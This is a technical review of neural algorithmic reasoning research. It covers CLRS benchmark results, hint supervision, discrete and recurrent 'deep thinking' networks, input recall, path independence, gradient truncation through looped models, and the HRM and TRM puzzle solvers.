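The best CLRS scores rose from about 80% in 2022 to about 97% in November 2026. *Attention at Absolute Zero* (Mohsenvand, 2026) reports the most recent scores, from a network that also keeps a state for every pair of items.

| Network | Hints in training | Average over 30 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Triplet-GMPNN (2022) | Yes | 80.0% |
| G-ForgetNet (2024) | Yes | 82.9% |
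| FloydNet (2026) | On 10 tasks | 96.6% |
| FloydNet (2026) | No | 94.8% |
| Mohsenvand's network, trained separately for each task (2026) | No | 97.0% |
| Mohsenvand's network, one for all tasks (2026) | No | 97.2% |

The early figures are uncertain. Yu and colleagues report that Triplet-GMPNN scored 100% on depth-first search, while Rodionov and Prokhorenkova report 48%. Using the lower score would reduce the model's average by almost two points. Part of the later rise in scores comes from more training data. FloydNet averaged 90.1% with the fixed training set and 96.6% with an unlimited supply of new examples, and its score on one string-matching task rose from 27% to 99%.

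Mohsenvand also reports an average of 98.0% from choosing different versions of the network for different tasks. Some of those choices were made after the results were known. Using the originally registered choices for all tasks gives an average of 94.8%.

Hints do not clearly help. *Towards Better Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Tasks* (2022) compared three processors with and without hints, and all three did worse with hints on most algorithms. Hints improved FloydNet's scores on six tasks, with the largest gain on depth-first search, from 75% to 100%. But they lowered its score on binary search from 94% to 25% and on Floyd–Warshall from 96% to 64%.

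That comparison is somewhat unfair to the versions with hints. Predicting hints takes so much memory that these versions had only 8 layers, against 32 to 80 for the others, and they still ran out of memory on nine tasks. But depth is unlikely to explain all of the gap, because Yu and colleagues also list results for three older networks on graphs of 160 nodes, and these too did worse with hints on Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm and on minimum spanning trees.

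### Sorting without following insertion sort

The insertion-sort study by Mylonas and Spyropoulos suggests why hints can be ineffective. They trained the official CLRS baseline on lists of 16 numbers and tracked the two parts of the loss separately. The output loss fell quickly, but the hint loss hardly changed over 1,000 training steps, and accuracy on a representative hint stayed low throughout.

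This fits the early sorted answers that they decoded from the hidden states. The decoded answer was sorted for 5 of the 64 lists at step 2, 13 at step 3, 32 at step 4 and 52 at step 10. The reference algorithm finished at step 14 for 5 of the lists and at step 15 for the other 59. Insertion sort rarely finishes sooner, because it puts one item in place per recorded step. A list of 16 takes all 15 steps unless its last item is already the largest, which is true of one in 16 random lists.

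A network could be quicker because the CLRS processor connects every item to every other. The output is a pointer from each item to the one before it in sorted order, so the network could compare each item with all the others at once and point to the largest item smaller than it. This would take only a step or two. The network's structure allows this, but nobody has shown that the trained network does it.

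The early answers alone would not be decisive, because the hint loss measures only what the hint decoder reads from the hidden state. A network could follow insertion sort perfectly and also keep a finished answer in the same vector. The low hint accuracy makes that explanation unlikely here. However, the study covers one algorithm and one baseline, and its loss curves cover a short training run. Yu and colleagues trained for up to 80,000 steps, and a longer run might have brought the hint loss down.

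### Discrete states

A continuous hidden state can encode a shortcut alongside the hints, and small errors in it can build up from step to step. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova prevent both by restricting every node and edge to one state from a short fixed list after each step. The selection is soft early in training, so that gradients can pass through it, and gradually becomes hard. Attention, which weighs the messages a node receives from its neighbours, is also hard, so each node takes exactly one message and a larger graph can't dilute it.

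Edge lengths and other numbers do not fit into a short list of states, so the network stores them separately and uses them only to choose between neighbours whose states rank equally. To update the numbers, it chooses from a few built-in operations, such as keeping a number, increasing it by one, or sending it to a neighbour to be added. In Dijkstra's algorithm, it therefore learns when to add two lengths, but the addition is exact even before training.

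Rodionov and Prokhorenkova trained with teacher forcing throughout. This works well here because choosing a discrete state removes small errors before the next step, so a network that has learned the right transitions receives exactly the states it saw in training. After 1,000 training steps on graphs of at most 16 nodes, their networks got every node right in every test graph, up to 1,600 nodes, on all six SALSA-CLRS problems. A single network trained on all six problems did the same. Without the discrete states, the design did no better than the baselines.

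Because the numbers of states and messages are finite, Rodionov and Prokhorenkova could also list every possible transition and check it against the algorithm. The transitions do not depend on the size of the graph, so this check covers graphs of any size and is much stronger evidence than a perfect test score.

Much of the algorithm is nevertheless specified before training starts. The hints define the states and the transitions between them, the numerical operations are built in, and the number of steps comes from the reference run. The design also limits which algorithms fit, since a node that takes only one message can't average over its neighbours in a single step.

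Training such a network without hints has proved much harder. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova tried it on breadth-first search and never got a perfect validation score. Their best networks used the k available states to number the nodes by distance from the source, so the method failed beyond distance k. The true algorithm needs only two node states.

### A discrete network for insertion sort

Mylonas and Spyropoulos adapted this design to insertion sort. Their network connects each item only to its immediate neighbours, so it cannot compare all the items at once. Every node is in one of six states that describe its role, such as "the item being inserted" or "the item to its left". Each edge carries a bit that records which of its two numbers is larger, so the network does not have to learn to compare numbers. It learns when neighbours should swap their numbers and how the roles should move along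 the list.

When 3 is the next item to insert in the list 2 4 6 3 7, the network should swap it with 6, then with 4, and then stop because 2 is smaller than 3. Then 7 has to become the next item to insert. But the last comparison was at the start of the list, and the node holding 7 receives messages only from its immediate neighbour. Mylonas and Spyropoulos therefore added a virtual node that collects information from all the edges and sends a summary to every item.

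The network trained on lists of 16 numbers with teacher forcing and then ran on its own predictions. It sorted every test list of length 16, 64 and 128, with every intermediate state correct. This is a demanding test of generalization to longer lists, because sorting a random list of 128 numbers takes 4,064 swaps on average, compared with 60 for a list of 16.

The success also depended on training the virtual node to predict whether the current insertion was finished. Without that target, the network sorted no lists, even of length 16, although the virtual node still received all the information it needed and the states and numbers still had their own targets.

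Mylonas and Spyropoulos thus supplied the layout, the comparisons, the roles, every intermediate state and the signal that ends each insertion. The network only had to learn a small table of transitions. The experiment shows that gradient descent can learn such a table exactly, but it gives little reason to expect the same for an algorithm that nobody has broken down this way.

### Removing the carried history

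Bohde and colleagues impose a lighter restriction. They argue that each CLRS hint contains the algorithm's entire current state, so the next step depends on nothing earlier. The hidden state from the previous step is then unnecessary, and it lets the network rely on irrelevant patterns. Their ForgetNet removes it, so the processor receives only the input and the current hints.

This change alone improved 23 of the 30 CLRS tasks, with gains of 67 percentage points on depth-first search and 25 on insertion sort. On some tasks, including Floyd–Warshall, ForgetNet did worse than the baseline. Bohde and colleagues attribute this to difficulties in training. Early predictions of the hints are poor, and without the hidden state, later steps have nothing better to work from. Gradients also pass back through many steps less easily. Their second version, G-ForgetNet, restores the hidden state through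 an adjustable gate and adds a penalty that encourages the gate to close.

ForgetNet needs no list of states or built-in arithmetic, so its design specifies much less of the algorithm than a discrete reasoner's does. Someone must still design complete hints, because a variable missing from them is lost after one step. Its results are also weaker. G-ForgetNet scored 74% on depth-first search at 64 nodes, while the discrete reasoner scored 100%.

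*Neural Algorithmic Reasoning with Causal Regularisation* (Bevilacqua, Nikiforou and colleagues, 2023) uses knowledge of the algorithm to create extra training data. Many different inputs lead to the same next step. On the five-node path, for example, attaching a sixth node to E does not change the search until it reaches E. The method generates such inputs and trains the network to treat them alike, which improved scores on larger problems by up to a factor of three. Someone has to know which changes to the input leave the next step the same, but the network itself stays general.

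*Richer Representations for Neural Algorithmic Reasoning via Auxiliary Reconstruction* instead adds a training objective that makes the encoder's vectors retain the current state of the algorithm, and reports consistent improvements across a wide range of CLRS tasks. Researchers are also applying recorded states to transformers. *ORION* (2026) includes a trial on eight CLRS tasks written as text, with training at 16 nodes and tests at 64.

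### Training without hints

When hints don't help, the simplest response is to train without them. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova (2023), in *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Without Intermediate Supervision*, trained networks only on problems and their final answers. They added an objective that regularises the intermediate computation without using the recorded states. Their networks were competitive with hint-trained ones on CLRS and much better at sorting.

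This approach builds in the least of the algorithm, and by 2026 it had also produced the highest average scores on CLRS. But the training doesn't push the network to reproduce any particular algorithm, so a high score isn't evidence that the network executes one faithfully.

### Choosing actions by reinforcement learning

*Tackling GNARLy Problems* (Schutz, Darvariu and colleagues, 2025) introduces GNARL, a framework in which the network chooses a node at each step and hand-written code carries out the update. For an algorithm that works on edges, the network picks the two ends of an edge one after the other. Simple rules restrict the allowed choices, which can guarantee that the result is a valid solution.

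A network can learn to imitate a known algorithm's choices. It can also learn through reinforcement learning, in which it tries choices and receives rewards. If J measures the quality of a state, the reward for moving from s to s′ is J(s′) − J(s). These rewards add up to the total improvement over the run, so training requires only a way to score the result, not recorded steps.

The framework can therefore accept any correct answer, whereas CLRS accepts only one. It also applies to problems that have no good algorithm to record. Schutz and colleagues report high rates of correct final states on several CLRS problems, though results vary more when training uses only rewards.

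GNARL hard-codes the part of the algorithm that hint training is supposed to teach. In a shortest-path algorithm, for instance, the code can perform the distance update while the network decides only where to apply it. This makes sense when the update is easy to write and choosing the next step is hard, as in many NP-hard problems. But for breadth-first search or sorting, the hand-written update is already much of the algorithm.

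### Building in operations instead of steps

A network can also learn without hints if its architecture supplies more of the algorithm's operations. Mohsenvand trained one such network on final answers alone. It uses numbers only through exact comparisons and rebuilds its state at every step from yes-or-no bits. It got every test input right on 9 of the 12 CLRS tasks whose answers depend on the numbers only through comparisons. It also solved depth-first search perfectly at 64, 96 and 128 nodes, while FloydNet and Mohsenvand's more general network both did poorly on that task without hints.

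Mohsenvand used no recorded states but adjusted parts of the design to the task. For example, depth-first search runs for as many steps as there are nodes, and on six tasks with edge lengths, a fixed rule adds up the routes. These choices require less knowledge than a full record of the algorithm's steps, but they still have to match the problem. String matching needs a running count, which this version cannot store, and it became exact only when Mohsenvand supplied the count as a fixed program.

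## Training from final answers alone

Deep thinking networks, which Schwarzschild and colleagues introduced in 2021, train only on problems and their final answers. They receive no solver, record of intermediate states or ready-made operations. Training has to find a step that works when repeated, and the main thing favouring such a step is the network's use of the same weights at every iteration.

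The architecture still helps a little. The recurrent block is convolutional, so each layer applies the same rule at every position, computing the new numbers there from the old ones at that position and its immediate neighbours. The network therefore accepts inputs of any size, and information travels only a few positions per step. This suits mazes and running parity, which local rules can solve.

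### The first results

Schwarzschild and colleagues trained networks to compute running parity on 10,000 strings of 32 bits, to solve 50,000 mazes of 9 by 9 cells, and to solve 600,000 easy chess puzzles by marking the squares where the best move starts and ends. Each network ran for a fixed number of steps in training. On harder problems, the researchers let it run longer and used the output from the step at which it was most confident. They counted an answer as correct only if every bit, pixel or square was right.

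The scores above 90% on longer parity strings came from the extra steps. Without them, networks trained with 9 to 11 steps solved 25% to 35% of 40-bit strings. Maze networks trained with 20 steps solved about half of the 13 by 13 mazes, and over 70% with five more steps. The improvement was smaller on harder chess puzzles.

The network's intermediate outputs appeared to show it working gradually. On one 40-bit string, it settled the early bits first and the last bits only at the final step, much like a program working from left to right. On one maze, it first marked two routes leading from the start and then dropped one.

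### How overthinking arises

The ordinary loss measures only the error at the last training step, so it can be lower for a rule that fails later, as it was with the learned step sizes. Suppose that a state s starts at 0, the right answer is 5, and training uses five steps. The rule s ← s + 1 gives exactly 5 at step 5, but then overthinks, giving 6, 7 and 8. The rule s ← (s + 5)/2 gets closer to 5 with every further step, but it has a higher loss because it has reached only 4.84 at step 5.

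The original design also lacks input recall, so the hidden state has to carry both the problem and the partial answer through every step. If errors damage the stored problem, the network cannot restore it. *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks* (Bansal, Emam and colleagues, 2022) measured how far the hidden state moved at each step on 13 by 13 mazes. In networks of the original design, the movement grew explosively. Similar networks trained on 32-bit strings also overthought on 24-bit ones, so harder problems were not the only cause of overthinking. Picking the most confident output helped only slightly.

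### Input recall and the progressive loss

Bansal and colleagues proposed two remedies. One, input recall, changes the update from s ← r(s) to s ← r([s, x]), where [s, x] is the hidden state s with the original problem x attached. An extra convolutional layer shrinks [s, x] back to the size of the hidden state. The state no longer has to store the problem, and the network can recompute anything the state loses.

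The progressive loss changes the training. It asks the network to finish the problem from a partial answer that the network itself has produced. With a limit of 30 steps, one update could go as follows:

1. Draw a random number n between 0 and 29, say 12. Then draw k between 1 and 30 − n, which is 18 here, say 9.
2. Run 12 steps on the problem without recording what derivatives need, and keep only the resulting state, s₁₂.
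3. Run 9 more steps from s₁₂, this time with derivatives, and compare the output at step 21 with the full correct answer. This gives the progressive loss.
4. Run a separate pass of 30 steps from the beginning, with derivatives throughout, and compute the ordinary loss at step 30.
5. Adjust the weights to reduce (1 − α) × ordinary loss + α × progressive loss.

The derivatives of the progressive loss stop at s₁₂, so the update improves what steps 13 to 21 do with that state but does not account for how different weights would have changed the state itself. The best α varied widely between tasks. Bansal and colleagues used 0.01 for mazes, 0.5 for chess and 1 for parity, where the ordinary loss therefore had no effect.

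This training discourages the network from counting steps, because the answer may be due after any number of steps from 1 to 30. It also exposes the network to its own unfinished and partly wrong states, so the network has to learn to repair them. But n + k never exceeds 30, so the network's behavior after 1,000 steps is still extrapolation.

### How far the trained networks got

Bansal and colleagues trained networks on 32-bit strings and 9 by 9 mazes with the 30-step limit, then ran them for many more steps on larger problems. The table gives the average share of problems solved at the best number of steps.

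| Design | 512-bit strings | 59 by 59 mazes |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 0% |
| Progressive loss only | 11% | 0% |
| Recall only | 96% | 83% |
| Recall and progressive loss | 97% | 97% |

The long strings are a proper test of length generalisation. A step with recall has five convolutional layers, and four more layers are outside the loop. Each layer moves information by at most one position, so after t steps information has travelled at most 5t + 4 positions. The last bit of a 512-bit answer depends on the first input bit, 511 positions away, so no network of this kind can solve such strings reliably in fewer than 102 steps.

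Recall accounts for nearly all of the accuracy on strings. Adding the progressive loss mostly made the networks faster, so that accuracy peaked at about 240 steps instead of 470. On mazes, it also reduced the variation between training runs from about 15 percentage points to less than one.

The random restart seems to matter too. When Bansal and colleagues fixed n at 0, so that every run began from the normal starting state, accuracy on 512-bit strings was 90%, below the 96% that recall reached with the ordinary loss. Varying the number of steps therefore did not help by itself in this experiment, though the 90% average has a spread of about six points, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Training with a loss that penalised long run times gave 72% on the strings. Maze networks trained with that loss solved 94% of 33 by 33 mazes but none of the 59 by 59 ones.

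The best networks solved 74% of a set of 100 mazes of 201 by 201 cells in 2,000 steps. Twenty of the failed solutions had a single wrong pixel out of 166,464, and none had more than seven. One network also solved a maze of 801 by 801 cells after 20,000 steps.

Accuracy improved much less on chess puzzles. On puzzles just harder than the training set, the original design peaked at 79% and the full design at 83%. The full design kept its accuracy as the number of steps increased, while the other designs became much less accurate after about 70 steps.

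These averages leave out networks that solved less than 99% of their training problems. This excluded about half of the chess networks, one in five of the maze networks with recall, and 6 of the 20 parity networks trained with the progressive loss alone. The averages therefore reflect how well successfully trained networks perform more than how often training succeeds.

### Swapping hidden states between mazes

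Bansal and colleagues then interfered with the networks during a run. In one test, they ran a network on maze B for 50 steps, then switched the recalled input to maze A while keeping the hidden state. Networks with both remedies solved maze A every time, taking 29 steps on average, compared with 22 from the normal start. Networks with recall alone solved it 97% of the time.

Networks without recall necessarily scored 0%, because they never receive maze A and can only continue solving maze B. Adding random noise to the state after the first step gives a fairer comparison, since the state still holds some information about the right maze. In that test, networks with recall solved every maze, while networks without it again solved none.

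A network with recall thus keeps correcting its state until it fits the current problem, and the starting state hardly matters. Replacing the state with zeros also did little harm. When Bansal and colleagues moved the end of an already solved maze two steps closer to the start, the networks corrected the path within a few iterations. The researchers also flipped one input bit of a parity string after the network had finished. The network took longest to recover when the bit was near the beginning of the string, where it affects the most answers, and recovery time fell steadily for bits closer to the end.

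None of this shows which procedure the network learned, because many different maze solvers would recover in the same way. Tests on differently built mazes came only later.

### Path independence

*Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation* (Anil, Pokle and colleagues, 2022) generalizes this insensitivity to the starting state. It calls a network path independent if the network's long-run behaviour on a given problem is the same from every starting state. The rule s ← s + 1 is not path independent, because runs that start at 0 and 9 stay 9 apart. Under the rule s ← (s + 1)/2, which is path independent, each step halves the gap between those runs, to about 0.009 after ten steps, and both approach 1.

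To measure the property, Anil and colleagues run the network on two problems from a state of zeros until each reaches a final state. They then rerun each problem from the other's final state and compare its new final state with its old one. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two states, averaged over problems, so 1 means that they point in the same direction. On 64-bit parity, a network that scored 0.99 had an accuracy of 100%, while one that scored 0.62 had 67%. They also searched for the most harmful starting states they could find, which cut the second network's accuracy to 0% but did not lower the first's.

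Path independence requires recall, because without it the problem influences the run only through the starting state. If all starting states led to the same end state, the network would give every problem the same answer. A network without recall therefore has to be sensitive to its starting state to fit its training data, which also leaves it sensitive to errors.

Random starts encourage path independence because the network is trained to give the same answer from every start. Anil and colleagues retrained 12 parity networks, starting half of each batch from zeros and half from random noise. They kept the zeros because the networks would start from zeros in use. Path-independence scores and accuracy both rose, on strings of the training length and on longer ones. Varying the number of steps had a similar effect, while penalizing networks for reaching the same final state from different starts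 lowered both.

These interventions are better evidence than the correlation across trained networks, although varying the number of steps also discourages overthinking directly, and a penalty can harm a network in other ways. The evidence from random starts is stronger because they change only where a run begins. Some very shallow networks trained with random starts performed poorly at their training depth but perfectly after many more steps.

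A network can be path-independent without reaching a fixed point. One maze network ended in a repeating cycle of states and still solved over 99.9% of mazes. Path independence also doesn't guarantee a correct answer, since a network that gives the same output for every input is path-independent. Among networks that had learned the task, though, agreement between runs from different starting states was a useful sign that an individual answer was right, even without a label.

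### Limiting how much a step can amplify differences

Random starts encourage path independence but don't guarantee it. In *Rethinking Deep Thinking*, Bear, Prügel-Bennett and Hare (2024) tried to guarantee it through the architecture. They found that the convolutional layers in trained recall networks could usually increase the norm of their inputs, so the hidden state might grow at every step until its values overflowed.

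They therefore constrain the update G so that, for any two states v and w on the same problem x,

‖G(v, x) − G(w, x)‖ ≤ K‖v − w‖, with K < 1.

K is a Lipschitz constant, a bound on how much one step can amplify the difference between two runs. If K is below 1, every step brings any two runs closer together, and the Banach fixed-point theorem guarantees that there is exactly one fixed point and that every run converges to it.

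A small K would make the network converge before it solves anything. Information from one end of a long string needs many steps to reach the other, and the constraint shrinks differences at every step. Over 100 steps, K = 0.5 shrinks a difference by a factor of more than 10³⁰, while K = 0.99 may leave 37% of it. Bear and colleagues therefore keep K just below 1.

The constraint applies to each part of the block. The weights of each convolution are divided by its spectral norm, the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector. An ordinary skip connection adds a layer's input to its output, which could nearly double a difference, so the block takes a weighted average of the two instead. The recalled problem needs no constraint because it is the same in both runs and cancels out of the difference.

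Bear and colleagues describe the resulting constant as approximate. Standard spectral normalisation flattens a convolution's weights into a matrix and measures that matrix's norm, which can underestimate how much the convolution amplifies its input. For example, a filter with three weights of 1/√3 has a flattened norm of 1 but multiplies a constant signal by about 1.73. The theorem applies only if the true constant is below 1.

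The new design was more reliable in small networks. Bansal and colleagues had used 400 channels per layer. With only 32, 28 of 30 constrained networks got more than 90% of 512-bit strings right, compared with 2 of 30 ordinary recall networks. The constraint may not account for all of the improvement, because the new design also changed the activation function and added bias terms and normalisation layers. Changing the activation function alone improved the recall networks as well.

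Results on other tasks were weaker. On chess, the constrained networks did about as well as recall networks and seemed to reach the same performance limit. On mazes, Bear and colleagues had to train with 17 by 17 grids, because 9 by 9 grids often led to trivial solutions that failed on larger mazes. They also tried the travelling salesperson problem, which is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities. For 30 cities with symmetric distances, the network's tours had an average length of 6.0, compared with 15.0 for random tours and 3.5 for always going to the nearest unvisited city.

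### What work from 2025 and 2026 kept

Recall has lasted better than the other devices. In *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) built it into Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter language model, along with random starting states and a random number of steps. They also tried giving the block the step number as an input, but the resulting models could not extrapolate. This fits the earlier argument against letting a network count its steps.

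Viakhirev, Borodin and colleagues (2026), in *Think Shallow, Solve Deep*, tested recall by removing part of it. In the full design, their networks receive the encoded problem once per step and again before each update. Without the second injection, the Sudoku block learned to leave its state unchanged and solved no puzzles harder than those in training.

In language models, the benefit of recall depends on the task. Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Looped Models Done Right*, trained otherwise identical models with and without recall. Recall raised scores by 6.6 percentage points on a set of reasoning tasks with worked examples and by 4 to 6 points on two coding tests, but lowered them by 3.6 and 2.5 points on two mathematics tests. They suggest that repeating the input may pull the state back toward it when a calculation requires the state to move away. They did not repeat the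 training with different random seeds, so the smaller differences could be chance.

Recall also adds computation. *Learning to Stop Overthinking at Test Time* (2025) notes that attaching the problem to the hidden state forces the state to match the input's size. The paper instead uses a gated recurrent unit, which controls how much of the old state each step overwrites and can run on a smaller state.

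The evidence for random starts is more mixed. Huang and colleagues found that random starts improved two of ten language benchmarks by more than a point and worsened four by more than a point. They conclude that random starts are unnecessary for looped language models, but they did not measure path independence or run the models for more steps than in training, where the benefit should appear. *Fixed Points Without Fixed Diffusion* (2026) ran such a test, with six kinds of starting state. Its networks, designed to reach a fixed point, kept their accuracy through 100 steps, while a comparison network trained for 20 steps eventually lost accuracy when run for longer.

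Some recent work uses random starts for nearly the opposite purpose, to get runs that end differently. *C-voting* (2026) runs a network from several starts and selects the result with the highest confidence. *Equilibrium Reasoners* (2026) describes both right and wrong answers as attractors, states towards which nearby runs move, and uses restarts to find a right one. Neither method could help a fully path-independent network, since all its runs would end the same way.

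### Overthinking after 2024

Varying the number of steps during training reduces overthinking but doesn't eliminate it. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026) found that a looped transformer's margin for the right answer shrank as it ran more steps, at every task difficulty, but shrank more slowly if the number of steps had varied in training. Huginn had recall, random starts and a varied number of steps in training, yet Viakhirev and colleagues found that its hidden state did not settle in any of the 2,585 cases they tracked. On a simple carrying task, Huginn's accuracy was 69% at 8 steps and 0% from 32 steps onwards.

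They propose a more direct remedy, a penalty on how far the hidden state moves in the last step that the network runs in training. In a network trained with 16 steps, removing this penalty cut accuracy on harder Sudoku puzzles from 34% to 3%. On a graph-search task, the network without it still reached 97% on the first untrained difficulty level, but by step 128 its accuracy had dropped by up to 37 points, depending on the level. Adding the penalty to a plain recurrent network raised its accuracy on long carries from 12% to 88% and stopped the overthinking. A penalty on changes in the output alone did neither, so the hidden state itself needs to settle. Settling is not enough, however, because one of their networks settled firmly on wrong answers.

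Viakhirev and colleagues also object to Lipschitz constraints, which limit how much each step can amplify differences. In their successful Sudoku networks, one step could amplify some differences about fivefold, although repeated steps shrank them. They argue that the computation depends on this temporary amplification, which the constraints remove.

For example, suppose each step replaces a pair of numbers (a, b) with (0.5a + 4b, 0.5b). A difference of (0, 1) between two starting pairs becomes (4, 0.5), then (4, 0.25), then (3, 0.125), and after ten steps its size is below 0.1. The update is stable in the long run, but requiring a Lipschitz constant below 1 would rule it out because the difference grows at first.

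The objection is weaker than it looks, at least for simple updates like this one, because if the network stores b at 16 times the scale, the 4 becomes 0.25 and the same calculation satisfies the constraint. Bear and colleagues' parity networks show that training can find constrained solutions on an easy task. We don't know whether it can also find them for Sudoku, since Viakhirev and colleagues inferred the harm from amplification they measured in unconstrained networks.

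## Sending gradients back through many steps

In the progressive loss of Bansal and colleagues, gradients flow back through part of a run and stop at the state where that part began. Anyone who trains a repeated block has to decide how far back to send gradients. This choice determines how much memory training needs and can change what the network learns.

### Full backpropagation and truncation

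Backpropagation through time unrolls all T steps. It stores the intermediate numbers from every step, then works backwards from the loss and adds up the effect of each use of the weights. This gives the exact gradient, but the memory needed grows in proportion to T. Gradient checkpointing uses less memory because it stores only some of the steps, but it takes more computation because it recomputes the others during the backward pass. *Deep Equilibrium Models* (Bai, Kolter and Koltun, 2019) gives the memory use of checkpointing as about the square root of the number of layers.

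Truncated backpropagation runs all T steps forward but sends derivatives back through only the last k, treating the state before them as a fixed input.

The update z ← az + b, with a between 0 and 1, shows what this leaves out. Repeating it leads to the fixed point b/(1 − a). A small increase in b raises the state at every step, and each later step multiplies the earlier increases by a. After a long run, the derivative of the state with respect to b is therefore

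1 + a + a² + a³ + … = 1/(1 − a).

The 1 comes from the last step, the a from the step before it, and so on. Truncation keeps the first k terms and drops a fraction aᵏ of the total, while the one-step gradient keeps only the 1.

| a | True derivative | Last 8 steps | One-step gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.99 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 5.70 | 1 |

At a = 0.9, each step removes only a tenth of the remaining distance to the fixed point. The one-step gradient is therefore accurate for updates that converge almost immediately and inaccurate for updates that need many steps. *One-step differentiation of iterative algorithms* (2023) reaches the same conclusion for algorithms whose error shrinks by a constant factor per step.

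With a single number, the one-step gradient has the right sign, and a larger learning rate could make up for its small size. With several numbers, its direction can be wrong too. For example, suppose gradient descent runs on the earlier bowl, with curvatures 1 and 9 and a step size of 0.2. The true derivatives of the answer with respect to b are −1 in the flat direction and −0.11 in the steep one, but the one-step gradient gives −0.2 for both.

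The one-step gradient can even have the wrong sign. Suppose the update replaces (p, q) with (b − 4q, b). The values settle after two steps at q = b and p = −3b, so the true derivative of p with respect to b is −3. The one-step gradient treats q from the previous step as a constant and gives +1, which would push b the wrong way. Fast settling therefore doesn't make the one-step gradient reliable if a step can also amplify differences, as the factor of 4 does here.

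*How Much Gradient Does Truncated Backprop Lose in Looped Transformers?* (Merin, 2026) measures the share of the gradient lost in nine looped language models. This share is |g − gₖ|/|g|, where g is the full gradient and gₖ comes from the last k passes through the block. Huginn's training used k = 8, which in a 32-pass run loses about 36% of the gradient for the layers Merin measured. A small model that Merin converted to a looped design lost 1.5% with k = 4. In most of the models, the backward signal shrinks by a roughly constant factor ρ per pass, and at moderate numbers of passes the lost share is close to ρᵏ, as in the scalar example. In one model, Ouro, the signal grows instead, and keeping two of its four passes loses 81%.

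Discarding most of the gradient need not make training much worse. Merin fine-tuned Parcae, another looped language model, for 600 steps. Backpropagating through only the last of 32 passes discards about four-fifths of its gradient, yet this raised the final loss by only about 0.04 nats (the unit of cross-entropy), while training the loop at all lowered it by 0.18. Merin could not show that the measured share of gradient discarded predicts this increase any better than k alone does. Because these models had already learned a useful update, the experiment may understate how much truncation hurts a network that has to learn one from scratch.

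### Differentiating at a fixed point

If a run has reached a fixed point, training can compute the exact gradient without storing the earlier steps. The fixed point satisfies z* = f(z*, x), where f is the block and x the problem. Differentiating both sides with respect to the weights θ gives

∂z*/∂θ = J ∂z*/∂θ + ∂f/∂θ, and so ∂z*/∂θ = (I − J)⁻¹ ∂f/∂θ.

J is the matrix of derivatives of the block's output with respect to its input state, taken at z*, and I is the identity matrix. The formula requires I − J to be invertible. In the scalar example, J is a and ∂f/∂b is 1, which gives 1/(1 − a) again. For a block that settles under repetition, (I − J)⁻¹ equals I + J + J² + …, and the one-step gradient keeps only the first term, I.

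This method is called implicit differentiation, and Bai and colleagues used it to train deep equilibrium models. A general-purpose equation solver finds z*, and another solver computes the gradient without building or inverting the large matrix. The memory needed doesn't depend on how many steps the solvers take. In language experiments, these models used up to 88% less memory than ordinary layered networks, with similar accuracy.

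A drawback of this approach for learning an iterative algorithm is that training does not directly favour a block that reaches its fixed point by repetition, because the gradient depends only on the block's behaviour at that point. For example, the update z ← −2z + 3 has a fixed point at 1, which an equation solver finds easily, but repeating the update from 0 gives 3, −3, 9 and so on, moving further from 1 each time. A designer who wants to run the block without a solver therefore needs a further constraint or test to make sure that it settles.

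### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model and deep supervision

*Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) used the one-step gradient to train HRM, a small puzzle solver. HRM has 27 million weights in two recurrent modules, each a four-layer transformer. The fast module updates its state from the problem and both modules' states. After every few fast updates, the slow module updates once from the result. In the experiments, a forward pass runs this cycle twice, with two fast updates and one slow update each time. Derivatives pass through only the last update of each module, so memory use stays constant however long the run is.

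Wang and colleagues wanted to stop the network from settling too early, because further steps would then achieve nothing. Each slow update changes the state the fast module settles towards, so the fast module starts changing again.

Most of the run's length comes from deep supervision, which links up to 16 forward passes, called segments. Training on one puzzle goes as follows:

1. Run one segment from the starting state and decode an answer.
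2. Compare it with the full correct answer and adjust the weights.
3. Keep the final state as plain numbers, with no derivatives attached.
4. Run the next segment from that state with the new weights, and repeat.

The network is thus trained to improve its own unfinished answers, as it is with the progressive loss. But because no derivatives cross from one segment to the next, training directly adjusts each segment only to improve its own answer, not to leave a more useful state for the next segment.

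*Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) points out that sending every segment's loss back through all earlier segments would make computation grow with the square of the number of segments. For 16 segments, that would take 136 backward passes through a segment, instead of the 16 needed when each loss goes back through only its own segment. HRM also learns when to stop, which lets training move on from puzzles the model has already solved.

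Trained on about 1,000 puzzles per task, HRM solved 55% of Sudoku-Extreme, a set of hard Sudoku puzzles, and 74.5% of 30-by-30 mazes. An ordinary transformer of the same size, trained on the same puzzles, solved no puzzles of either kind.

### The Tiny Recursive Model

Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) objected in *Less is More* that HRM's one-step gradient relies on a fixed point that the network probably never reaches. HRM runs only four module updates before the two for which it computes derivatives. Wang and colleagues plotted a longer run as evidence that the states settle, but the states were still changing at the end of it.

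Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) doesn't need this assumption. It has one two-layer network f and two states, a current answer y and a working state z. Each cycle repeats z ← f(x + y + z) six times and then updates the answer once with y ← f(y + z). A segment runs three cycles. The first two update the states without tracking gradients, and gradients pass back through all seven calls to f in the third. Deep supervision again links up to 16 segments.

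TRM solved 87.4% of Sudoku-Extreme puzzles with 5 million weights. When it was trained with the one-step gradient instead of a gradient through the full last cycle, it solved 56.5%. Sending derivatives through only the last four of the seven calls did not improve on the full cycle, and solving for an actual fixed point was slower and less accurate. The longer gradient uses more memory, and training ran out of memory when each cycle had 12 updates of z instead of 6.

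This is strong evidence against the one-step gradient for this network and task, but it doesn't support full backpropagation through time, because TRM also truncates heavily. A complete run can have 336 calls, but derivatives reach only 7 of the 21 calls in a segment and none in earlier segments.

### What drove the scores on ARC-AGI

HRM became widely known for its score on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver sees two or three pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that links them and applies it to a new grid. Wang and colleagues reported 40.3% on the public puzzles. When the benchmark's organisers tested HRM, it scored 32% on hidden ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and 2% on the harder ARC-AGI-2.

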